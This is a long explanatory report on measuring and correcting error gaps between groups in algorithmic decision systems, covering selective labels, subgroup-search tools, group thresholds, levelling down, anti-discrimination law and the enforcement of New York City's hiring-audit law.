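Even a lender that knows every applicant's group doesn't learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Outcomes recorded only for accepted applicants are called selective labels, and they can hide a large gap in error rates between groups. In the invented example below, each group has 1,000 applicants, of whom 800 would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
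|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 750 | 500 |
| Accepted and repaid | 720 (96%) | 480 (96%) |
| Rejected | 250 | 500 |
| Rejected but would have repaid (not on record) | 80 | 320 |
| Creditworthy applicants wrongly rejected | 10% | 40% |

The lender's records show equal repayment rates, which looks fair, and fewer acceptances from B, which could happen without bias. If only 53 of B's 500 rejected applicants would have repaid, the lender would have wrongly rejected 10% of creditworthy applicants in each group, and its records would be the same.

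Equal opportunity compares how often creditworthy people in each group get a loan. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that this comparison is useless when it includes only accepted applicants, because they all got a loan and the gap between groups is always zero.

Lenders often use a model to estimate the missing outcomes, a practice called reject inference and described in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021). But the model learns mainly from accepted applicants. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that the resulting error in a group's estimated share of creditworthy people equals the group's rejection rate times the model's average error on its rejected applicants. In the example, the lender rejected half of B's applicants. If the model underestimates their repayment rate by 20 percentage points,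 its estimate of B's creditworthy share will be 10 points too low. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) calculates bounds instead of guessing the missing outcomes.

The most direct remedy is to accept some rejected applicants at random. If the lender gave loans to 50 of the 500 in group B, about 32 would repay. The estimated repayment rate of 64% would have a margin of error of 13 points, small enough to rule out the innocent explanation. About 18 borrowers would default, or about 45 if the innocent explanation were true, which would harm them as well as the lender. A lender can reduce these losses by choosing only applicants just below its threshold, but it would then learn nothing about the rest. Random acceptance is also much harder to defend where a mistake could kill someone.

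Differences in leniency between judges provide another source of evidence. Suppose cases go to judges at random, and when a judge releases 70% of defendants, 20% of those released miss court or are arrested for a new crime. For judges who release 80% and 90%, the rates are 24% and 28%. Extending the line suggests that the rate would be 32% if a judge released everyone.

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) applied this method to 595,186 New York City cases and 268 judges. The researchers built a model that predicts misconduct without using race, and set its threshold to release 73% of defendants, as the judges did. It recommended release for white defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Most of the gap came from defendants who would have missed court or been arrested if released.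 The paper estimates that the model would have released about 65% of the white defendants in this group and 49% of the Black defendants.

An estimate based only on released defendants was 1.2 points lower, so selective labels made little difference in this case, perhaps because the judges released most people. A lender that rejects most applicants may be missing far more. The method also needs decision-makers who differ in leniency and receive similar cases, which a lender with one automated threshold doesn't have.

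Following up successful appeals is cheaper, but some groups may be less likely to appeal than others. Suppose that 40% of the wrongly rejected applicants in A appeal and win, compared with 10% in B, perhaps because more people in B have limited English. Each group would then have 32 successful appeals, although the lender wrongly rejected four times as many people in B as in A. Successful appeals can prove that particular decisions were wrong, but counting them is a poor way to measure the gap in error between groups.

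### Groups that nobody listed

Even with complete records, an organisation may not think to check the group its system serves worst. Software can search for such groups, including those defined by combinations of traits that fairness gerrymandering would hide. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) describes an earlier tool, SliceFinder, that looks for groups with unusually high error. It reports only groups that can be described with a few traits and whose excess error is statistically significant and above a minimum size. SliceFinder must first divide numerical traits such as age into bands, and a badly chosen band can hide a problem.

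Debelak's own tool, FairTree, works without first dividing people into bands. For age, it sorts people from youngest to oldest and keeps a running total of how far each person's error is from the average. If the model works equally well at every age, the total stays fairly close to zero. If the model marks essays by under-15s too harshly, the total moves steadily away from zero until age 15 and then returns. If the movement is too large to be chance, FairTree splits the data at the turning point and searches each part again. It also reports whether a group's errors lean in one direction or are more scattered.

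The main danger is chance findings. With 20 yes-or-no traits, there are 760 groups defined by two traits. Testing each at the 5% level would produce about 38 false alarms even if the model performed equally well for every group. FairTree corrects for the number of traits it tests. In Debelak's simulations of 100 people with no real differences, its main test raised a false alarm in 2% of runs. Another tool, SliceLine, raised one in 94% of runs when Debelak set it to be as sensitive as possible. At its default setting, it raised no false alarms but missed every real difference. Debelak designed both FairTree and the simulations, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

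FairTree often misses problems that affect small groups. When 50 of 500 people had errors a quarter of a mark larger than everyone else's, it detected a problem in 32% of runs, compared with 91% when there were 100 such people. It can also attribute errors to the wrong trait. In one simulation, the model marked essays on one topic unfairly, and boys and girls tended to choose different topics. FairTree detected a problem in every run but identified the correct cause in only 66% of them.

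An organisation should therefore treat the results of a search as suspicions and test them on new data. Of 38 chance findings, only about two would pass a second test at the 5% level. A search cannot find a group that the recorded traits don't describe, such as speakers of a particular dialect when dialect was not recorded, so user complaints remain useful for identifying groups to check.

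## Experiments on correcting a gap

An organisation that has confirmed a gap on new data can respond in eight main ways, and each suits a different cause of error.

| Response | Cause it addresses | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Collect more data from the group | Too few examples, or too little recorded about each person | Slow, and no help if the labels are wrong |
| Retrain with different weights | The model fits the majority's pattern at the group's expense | Predictions for other groups can get worse |
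| Change the label | The model predicts a poor proxy, such as cost for illness | Requires a better measure of the real outcome |
| Move the threshold for everyone | The system makes too many errors of one kind | More errors of the other kind |
| Set a threshold for each group | Scores are spread differently in each group, so one threshold gives unequal error rates | People with the same score get different decisions, which may be unlawful |
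| Send uncertain cases to people | The recorded data do not settle the case | Takes staff time, and people also make mistakes |
| Restrict the use | The system fails only for some groups or settings | Those groups lose any benefit from it |
| Withdraw the system | Nobody can find or fix the cause | The previous method may have been worse |

A correction that doesn't address the cause of a gap may have no effect. Adding more records from Black patients would not have helped the health algorithm that predicted costs, because the new records would have had the same misleading label. Even a correction that works may not last. British police raised their threshold, then reversed the change. Amsterdam withdrew its fraud model after reweighting the data failed to make it fair.

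Sending uncertain cases to people can affect groups very unequally. In the earlier example of an optimal model, only group B's scores were close to the threshold. A hospital that referred every patient with a score between 30% and 70% to a doctor would refer all of group B and none of group A. This would narrow the gap only if the doctors had information that the model lacked.

### A separate threshold for group B

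Suppose a hospital has 8,000 patients in group A and 2,000 in group B, and 10% of each group have a disease. It examines everyone with a predicted risk above 25% and misses 10% of the sick patients in A and 30% of those in B. It could lower B's threshold until the two false negative rates are equal. If it can't do more examinations, it also has to raise A's threshold.

| | One threshold | Lower threshold for B | Equal rates, no extra examinations |
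|---|---|---|---|
| Sick patients missed in A | 80 of 800 (10%) | 80 (10%) | 120 (15%) |
| Sick patients missed in B | 60 of 200 (30%) | 20 (10%) | 30 (15%) |
| Healthy patients examined in A | 360 of 7,200 (5%) | 360 (5%) | 260 (3.6%) |
| Healthy patients examined in B | 90 of 1,800 (5%) | 270 (15%) | 200 (11%) |
| Total examinations | 1,310 | 1,530 | 1,310 |

Lowering B's threshold finds 40 more sick patients in B and adds 180 needless examinations there, without affecting anyone in A. If the total number of examinations cannot rise, 30 more sick patients in B are diagnosed but 40 fewer in A, so the hospital misses ten more sick people overall. Both changes create a gap in false positives between the groups.

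Separate thresholds aim only to narrow the gap, and in the simulations by Roy and colleagues they did so in all 48 runs. Recalibrating each group's scores narrowed it in only 19, presumably because accurate scores can still lead to unequal error rates.

### Eight evaluations of group thresholds

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* tests ThresholdOptimizer on real data. This method, part of the free toolkit Fairlearn, leaves the trained model unchanged and chooses a separate threshold for each group. The study applied it to two or three types of model in each of eight evaluations, for a total of 21 combinations. One set of runs aimed for equal selection rates and another for equal error rates. The results below are in percentage points and are for gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees.

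| What the model predicts | Groups | Gap in selection rates, before and after | Gap in error rates, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS data) | Race | 85.7 → 57.1 | 100 → 65.9 |
| High income | Race | 30.2 → 37.3 | 76.7 → 41.7 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race | 35.1 → 3.0 | 52.8 → 0.7 |
| The same, without race as an input | Race | 34.2 → 1.4 | 51.8 → 1.6 |
| Heavy use of health care | Race | 9.2 → 1.3 | 5.6 → 3.9 |
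| School maths results | Sex | 23.7 → 21.5 | 31.4 → 11.4 |
| Default on consumer loans | Income band | 2.4 → 1.8 | 5.3 → 4.9 |
| Default on farm loans | Type of business | 0.9 → 3.1 | 7.3 → 17.7 |

Across all the models, the gap in selection rates narrowed in 9 of the 14 combinations where it started above 20 points and widened in 3 of the 4 where it started below 5 points. The study therefore recommends measuring the gap before applying a correction.

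Most of the failures on large gaps came from how the study measured them. The COMPAS test data included only one Native American defendant and seven Asian defendants, and the gap between the best and worst group depended on them. Leaving out groups of fewer than 30 people reduces the 100-point gap in the table to 29.6 points before any correction. With small groups left out, the correction on income, which had appeared to fail, cut the gap from 30.2 to 7.8 points, and 13 of the 14 large gaps narrowed. The exception was in a model of school maths results that had almost memorised its training records. Thresholds chosen on those records widened the gap from 23.5 to 36.3 points, but thresholds chosen on records the model had not seen cut it to 0.7.

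The method widened 3 of the 4 small gaps, but two details weaken this as evidence that it harms systems with small gaps. One of the three gaps grew only from 1.8 to 1.9 points. The other two come from the farm loans, where the groups are types of business rather than people.

On the consumer loan data, the correction caused a different kind of harm. Before the correction, the model flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as the richest quarter. Afterwards the ratio was almost exactly 1, but the model flagged about 40% of borrowers in every income band, up from less than 4%, although only 20% defaulted. A lender that refused everyone flagged would turn away about ten times as many people as before. The equality requirement may not be the main reason for this increase, because the method also changed what the thresholds were meant to optimise, and the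 study did not test that change separately. The same problem affects the study's figures for lost accuracy, which ranged from 1 to 16 points for nearly identical improvements on the bar exam data.

### Retraining and new data

In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared eight corrections on five datasets, including COMPAS and records of income, credit and health care. They used four types of model and repeated each test 20 times. In the table, "qualified" people are those whose true outcome was the favourable one, such as good credit. The figures are averages over 32 tasks, each comparing two groups.

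| Correction | Qualified people selected, advantaged group | Qualified people selected, disadvantaged group | Unqualified people selected, advantaged group | Unqualified people selected, disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 60.5% | 33.4% | 22.9% |
| Reweighting the training data | 64.6% | 66.1% | 29.1% | 26.7% |
| Rebalancing the data and removing suspect labels | 66.9% | 68.7% | 29.9% | 27.9% |
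| Penalising predictions that reveal the group | 65.4% | 64.9% | 33.4% | 23.5% |
| Adjusting predictions after training | 66.0% | 63.1% | 32.3% | 28.7% |

Rebalancing had the best average results. It raised the share of qualified people selected by about 8 points in the disadvantaged group and lowered it by 3.5 points in the advantaged group. But in one task it cut that share in the advantaged group from 53.9% to 18.2%, so an organisation needs to test a correction on its own data rather than rely on the average.

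The evidence on collecting data is weaker. The census experiment by Chen, Johansson and Sontag and the image experiments by Alloula and colleagues both varied how much of an existing dataset was used to train a model. In the image experiments, more data helped in some cases but not others. Neither study collected data from new people, who may differ from those already in the dataset.

### Levelling down

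The hospital in the example could also close its gap by raising only A's threshold, until it missed 30% of the sick patients in both groups. This would leave 160 more sick people in A undiagnosed and help nobody in B. Philosophers call this levelling down. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that many fairness methods do this, either by making every group worse off or by bringing better-served groups down to the level of the worst-served. They accept that levelling down might sometimes be justified, but find that researchers do not do the measurement and analysis needed to justify it.

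*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* supports the objection for group thresholds. On four prediction tasks with American census data, thresholds that equalised error rates reduced accuracy by 13.3 points both for the whole population and for the worst-served combination of race and sex. On a measure that gives equal weight to people with and without the outcome, the losses were 5.7 and 3.2 points respectively. When thresholds narrowed a race or sex gap, accuracy stayed within one point of the original model's in only 1.7% of cases.

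The same study measured how often a correction that narrowed a gap by race or by sex made things worse for groups defined by both. This happened in 94% of cases with group thresholds, but in 36% and 30% with two methods that change the training data. The figure was 55% when the uncorrected model was rerun with different random numbers, so those two methods did no detectable harm of this kind.

Levelling down has also occurred in a deployed system. After Meta settled the American government's lawsuit over housing adverts, it changed its software to show such adverts more evenly. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* used experiments with real adverts and reports that the change reduced differences between groups but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the adverts. The settlement did not require the total number of people reached to stay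 the same.

But the objection doesn't apply to every correction. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, the share of qualified people selected in the disadvantaged group rose significantly in 142 of 256 combinations of method and task and fell in 11. In the advantaged group, it fell in 130 and rose in 19. These methods mostly moved benefits from one group to another. Some people will also oppose that, but for a different reason. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) separates losses caused by a fairness method from losses that are unavoidable because places are limited. For example, if a college has 100 places, admitting more people from one group means admitting fewer from another.

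Another reply, close to Hellman's view of unequal error ratios, is that equality can be a test rather than a goal. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) treats group criteria as a check for structural injustice, so making the system worse for A would only hide the problem. This is convincing, but the hospital still has to decide what to do once it knows the cause of the gap.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell instead propose a minimum rate for every group. The hospital might require the system to find at least 85% of sick patients in each. Group A already meets this standard, so the hospital would lower B's threshold and pay for about 140 more examinations. If it could not pay for them, it would again have to take examinations from A.

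A minimum can also permit levelling down. A system that finds 95% of sick patients in one group and 90% in another could get worse for both and still meet the minimum. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) prevents this by combining equality with a separate floor for each group's results. If each floor is set at that group's current results, a correction cannot make any group worse off. Giving more weight to the worst-off group can have a similar effect. In a model of repeated decisions, *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) shows that doing so never lowers any group's acceptance rate, whereas giving more weight to equality can.

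### Why separate thresholds may be illegal

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means deciding based on a trait such as race, from disparate impact, which means using an apparently neutral rule that disadvantages a group without sufficient business need. Setting a lower threshold for one race reduces disparate impact but is itself disparate treatment.

In hiring, the EEOC's *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964* explicitly forbids employers to "use different cutoff scores for" job-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress added this rule in 1991 to stop "race norming", the practice of converting test scores according to how people ranked within their own racial group. A model that scores applicants closely resembles such a test. Other laws cover age and disability, which are not on this list.

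Even a correction that treats every applicant alike can be unlawful if race is the reason for it. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which a city discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because of their racial effect. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment of the white firefighters who might have been promoted. To discard the results lawfully, the city needed strong evidence that using them would have made it liable for discrimination.

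Lenders leave race and sex out of their models for similar reasons, and this can cause errors. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) examined about 80,000 personal loans from an American online lender. Its model overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers. Adding race and sex to the model would correct both errors, but would presumably make loans more expensive for Black borrowers. People who want accurate scores and people who want to help a disadvantaged group may therefore disagree about the correction.

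European Union law also strictly limits the use of different thresholds for different groups. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) compares such thresholds to hiring quotas, which the EU's Court of Justice has limited in several cases. In *Kalanke*, the court rejected automatic priority for women over equally qualified men. In *Marschall*, it accepted a similar policy because an individual man's circumstances could still tip the balance in his favour. In *Abrahamsson*, it rejected a policy of hiring a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man. An employer might therefore be able to treat scores within 0.05 of each other as a tie and prefer the under-represented group, provided that someone reviews each case. The court would probably reject a generally lower threshold for women.

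All of this assumes that the scores measure merit. Weerts and colleagues argue that if past recruiters underrated women, a model trained on their decisions will too, and correcting it prevents discrimination rather than giving women a preference. The Dutch human rights institute similarly judged that the dating app Breeze had to act, and that recommending dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as others would not be preferential treatment. Proving that the scores are wrong is difficult, because the data alone can't show whether a difference comes from biased labels or from real inequality.

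According to Weerts and colleagues, the safer corrections address the cause of the error. An organisation can choose a better label, gather different data or give a minority's examples more weight in training. None of these requires a different rule for each group when the system makes decisions. Extra weight can distort the risk scores if the groups' base rates differ, so the organisation should check calibration afterwards.

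### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Developers can usually build many models that are about equally accurate but make different mistakes. They can train a large number of models that don't use race, then compare their accuracy and their effects on each group. If one model is 80% accurate and selects Black applicants at 0.72 times the rate of white applicants, and another is 79.7% accurate with a ratio of 0.85, an employer can choose the second. Choosing a model this way requires records of race, but the chosen model applies the same threshold to everyone.

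Such a model matters in court because, as *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains, a person suing over a practice that disadvantages a group can win even if the company justifies it, by showing that an alternative would serve the company equally well with less disparity. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and Kim, 2024) argues that an equally accurate and less discriminatory model almost always exists, so a company that could have found one with reasonable effort cannot call its own model necessary. It also argues that the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-based college admissions does not forbid the search. An employer that chooses its model before anyone applies seems safer than the city in *Ricci*, which threw out exam results after the candidates had sat the exam.

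*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) found that retrained models varied much more in their disparities than in their accuracy, so the one with the least disparity could be chosen with little loss of accuracy. The experiments used small public datasets, and the researchers warn that lenders, who have far more data on each person, may get different results.

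A long search can also select a model whose measured gap is small only by chance. Suppose 1,000 models all have a true gap of 10 points, and the measurement errors are independent with a standard error of 2 points. The smallest measured gap would typically be about 3.5 points, but testing that model on new data would typically give a gap of about 10.

Some lenders already do this on a large scale. In interviews for *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), a few people described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest within 1–2% of the best performance. Other companies searched much less thoroughly, and interviewees complained that regulators had never said how to test for disparities. The pressure to search is now weaker. In August 2026, the Federal Trade Commission joined other federal agencies in no longer enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and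 others, won't enforce disparate impact*). In October, two civic groups sued the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau for removing or narrowing three protections in its fair-lending rules (Rouzer 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Job applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII.

The search usually compares selection rates, so developers should compare error rates as well. The search also cannot make up for a bad label, such as cost used as a proxy for illness.

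## Legal duties and surveys: how much monitoring is done

None of the main European and American rules on AI bias requires an organisation to calculate each group's error rates at regular intervals. Most let the organisation choose the measure, the groups or the timing. A New York City law on hiring tools specifies all three, but the measure it requires is selection rates, not error rates.

| Rule | What it requires | Groups | How often | Status in December 2026 |
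|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Examine data for bias, state accuracy, monitor performance | Not listed | No set interval | Duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Publish an independent audit of selection rates | Sex, race and ethnicity, and their combinations | Every year | In force since July 2023 |
| Colorado's AI law | Disclose, keep records, offer human review | Not listed | No bias test | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
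| US health department's rule on patient care tools | Make reasonable efforts to find risky tools and reduce discrimination | Race, colour, national origin, sex, age, disability | No set interval | Applied from May 2025 |
| US law on disparate impact in hiring | No test, but employers are liable for unjustified disparities | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin | No set interval | Applicants can sue, but federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing it |

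### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places most of its duties on providers of high-risk systems. High-risk systems include those used for hiring, credit, welfare and policing, as well as safety components of regulated products such as medical devices.

The European Commission's *Article 10* sets out providers' current duties on data. They must examine their training, validation and test data for biases likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures against any they find. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people the system is meant for. Providers must also state their assumptions about what the data measure. This may be the most useful duty, because the developers of the American health algorithm would have had to write down that they were treating cost as a measure of need.

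The European Commission's *Article 13* requires a system's instructions to state its expected accuracy and, "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups. A provider could use that qualification to argue that average accuracy is enough. Article 15, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of systems that keep learning after launch to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A fraud model that learns only from the claimants it flagged carries this risk, because investigators find fraud mainly where the model sends them.

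Article 72 requires providers to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, in proportion to its risks, to check whether it still meets the Act's requirements (the European Commission's *Article 72* has the amended text). It doesn't specify groups, measures or intervals. Because the bias duties in Article 10 concern datasets, a provider might claim that tracking overall accuracy is enough. A regulator could reply that checking whether the data still represent the people being judged requires looking at groups. The regulator's reading seems more sensible, but the wording doesn't settle the question.

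Providers also depend on customers for much of the data, and Article 72 exempts police forces' sensitive operational data. The supplier of a police face search system might therefore never see the records it needs to work out which groups its wrong candidates came from.

The Act originally required the Commission to write a binding template for monitoring plans. The European Union's 2026 amendment replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. It also postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The amendment did not postpone Article 72, but in practice that article cannot apply until the rules that define which systems are high-risk do.

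One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest. Providers therefore don't yet know which bias tests regulators will accept.

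Many systems will escape the requirements for longer. A supplier that puts a hiring tool on the market in November 2027 can keep selling it indefinitely without meeting them, unless it changes the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The evidence on drift weakens the case for exempting unchanged designs, because an error gap can widen even when nobody changes the model.

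Most providers will also face no outside check before launch. Among the listed uses, such as hiring, credit and policing, outside assessors currently cover only biometric systems, so the supplier of a hiring or credit tool assesses itself. Regulators can still investigate later. Public bodies that enforce equality law can ask a regulator for a system's documentation, which the regulator must obtain from the company where necessary. The documentation will help an equality body only if the company has made useful measurements.

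### American duties after Colorado's retreat

Colorado came closest to requiring American companies to look for bias across many kinds of decision. Its 2024 law would have made them use reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, assess the impact of high-risk uses and run a risk-management programme, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. They would also have had to tell the state's attorney general about any discrimination they knew of or could reasonably foresee. Employers would also have faced annual reviews, according to Proskauer's *What Colorado AI Law's Major Rewrite Means for Employers*.

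None of this took effect. Legislators first delayed the law to 30 June 2026 and then replaced it with SB 26-189, which starts on 1 January 2027. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments. It keeps disclosure and record-keeping duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Developers must describe a system's intended and harmful uses and the categories of its training data, according to IAPP's *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency*.

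The new law also lets people ask for human review. A company could count how many decisions its reviewers overturn in each group, but groups may ask for review at different rates, so the counts would be a poor measure of the error gap. Enforcement may also start late. LawFuel reported in June 2026 that a court had suspended enforcement until 14 days after a ruling on a request by the AI company xAI to block the law, and that xAI would not have to file the request until the state had finished writing its rules.

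The federal health department's 2024 rule implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. It forbids hospitals and other organisations that receive federal health funding from discriminating through the tools they use to support decisions about patients. From 1 May 2025 it also required them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

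Looking for tools that use these traits is a sensible way to find old medical formulas that adjust for race, but it does not reliably find concentrated error. The health algorithm that used cost as a proxy for illness did not use race at all, so a hospital could have searched diligently under this duty and left the algorithm off its list, though the general ban on discrimination would still have applied.

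Liability for disparate impact gave companies another reason to test, because a neutral-looking model that disadvantaged a group could lead to a federal investigation. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs agencies to give such cases as low a priority as the law allows. Rejected applicants can still sue, but they usually know only their own result. To show a disparity, they need selection rates for whole groups. The employer holds that data, and a federal investigator would have been better placed to demand it.

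### How Local Law 144 measures bias

New York City's law applies to tools that score or select people for jobs or promotions. An employer may use one only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor reports each group's selection rate and its impact ratio, which is that rate divided by the highest group's rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8.

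That ratio equals the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, but New York City's Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144, although this might well lead to a lawsuit under Title VII.

A perfect ratio is also compatible with a large error gap, as in this invented example.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
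| Selected | 400 | 400 |
| Suitable for the job | 500 | 500 |
| Suitable but rejected | 140 (28%) | 260 (52%) |
| Unsuitable but selected | 40 (8%) | 160 (32%) |

The impact ratio is 1 for both sexes, yet the tool rejects more than half of the suitable women. It seems to be choosing among women almost at random. Conversely, if 500 men and 300 women were suitable and the tool selected exactly those people, it would make no errors but have an impact ratio of 0.6.

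Many tools score each applicant and leave the employer to choose the cutoff. The auditor of such a tool reports the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. Suppose half of the men and half of the women do, so the ratio of the two shares is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 200 of 2,000 applicants, and those are 150 men and 50 women, the ratio that matters to applicants is 50 to 150, or 0.33, which the audit would not show.

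The law leaves out age and disability. Research by Groves and others, summarised by Gerchick and colleagues, attributes the narrow list of traits and the narrow definition of a hiring tool to industry lobbying. Auditors may also omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which in practice often excludes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

### What employers published

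For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Wright and colleagues explain that nobody can tell how many employers were breaking the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer that publishes nothing may be breaking the law, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may not use one. The researchers call this "null compliance". One of them, Jacob Metcalf, said that employers had "almost unlimited discretion" over whether they were within the law's scope (NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024)).

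The reports they found contained 386 impact ratios, of which 96% were above 0.8. Employers with worse results may have decided, on their lawyers' advice, that the law did not apply to them, so these ratios are weak evidence about hiring tools in general.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and found 44 reports from July 2023 to early November 2024, containing 116 audits. About 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had posted a report. An industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though not all such software falls under the law.

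In this larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This percentage can't be compared directly with Wright and colleagues' 4%, which is the share of individual ratios below 0.8. An audit that reports 17 ratios, each with an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, has a 50% chance of including at least one such ratio. All the low ratios in the larger collection involved race, either alone or combined with sex.

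The bigger problem is what the audits left out. In 83% of them, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter by supposing that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group:

lowest possible rate = selected / (known applicants + unknown applicants)

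highest possible rate = (selected + unknown applicants) / (known applicants + unknown applicants)

Suppose a tool selects 180 of 400 applicants known to be Black, a rate of 45%, while the most-selected group has a rate of 50%. The published ratio is 0.9. If there are also 100 applicants of unknown race, the true rate for Black applicants could be as low as 36%, if all 100 were Black and rejected, or as high as 56%, if all 100 were Black and selected. The ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.72 to 1.12. Of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check in this way, 70% might have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they instead spread the unknown applicants across groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

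An employer may also rely on an audit that covers few or none of its own applicants, because the law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool. The Stanford hiring study showed how pooling can hide adverse impact in particular jobs, and Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of the published audits. The reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on tools from the supplier HireVue seemed to share results from the same analyses.

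Auditors may use "test data" if there is too little real data, as they did in 16% of the reports. One auditor generated applicants' scores at random. With enough invented applicants, about half of every group will score above the median, so the impact ratios will be close to 1 whatever the real tool does.

### How the city enforced the law

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) sets fines of up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. A company that used an unaudited tool for a year could in theory owe more than $500,000. But by September 2024, more than a year after the law took effect, the city had brought no enforcement actions, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

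In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city department responsible for the law, covering July 2023 to June 2025. The department had found one possible violation among 32 companies, and the state's auditors found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The 17 were instances of potential non-compliance, so the number of actual violations could be lower, but the gap still suggests that the department's checks were not thorough.

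DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints. Even well-handled complaints would be a weak basis for enforcing this law. According to the Comptroller's statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), applicants often don't know that a tool has screened them, and the department had trouble spotting violations by employers that disclosed nothing.

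The department has promised to adopt most of the state audit's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells the bias audits that the law requires, so it has an interest in telling employers that stricter enforcement is coming.

The city has a similar problem with its own systems. A 2026 state audit found that the city relies on agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual report listed a record number of tools. That may reflect better reporting or more tools, but the count doesn't measure whether the tools make more errors for some groups than for others.

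### Hospitals and medical devices

The best survey of practice covers American hospitals. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed a 2023 American Hospital Association survey and found that 65% of hospitals used AI or other predictive models. Of these, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had checked for bias.

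Hospitals were more likely to have done these checks if they developed their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system. The lower rate among hospitals using models built elsewhere is worrying, because their patients are more likely to differ from those used to develop the models.

The 44% figure probably overstates how many hospitals were monitoring an error gap. A hospital could truthfully say it had checked for bias if it had compared average scores by sex once, before launch. The survey also predates the health department's duty to look for risky tools, so it can't show whether that duty has had any effect. Repeating the survey would be an easy way to find out.

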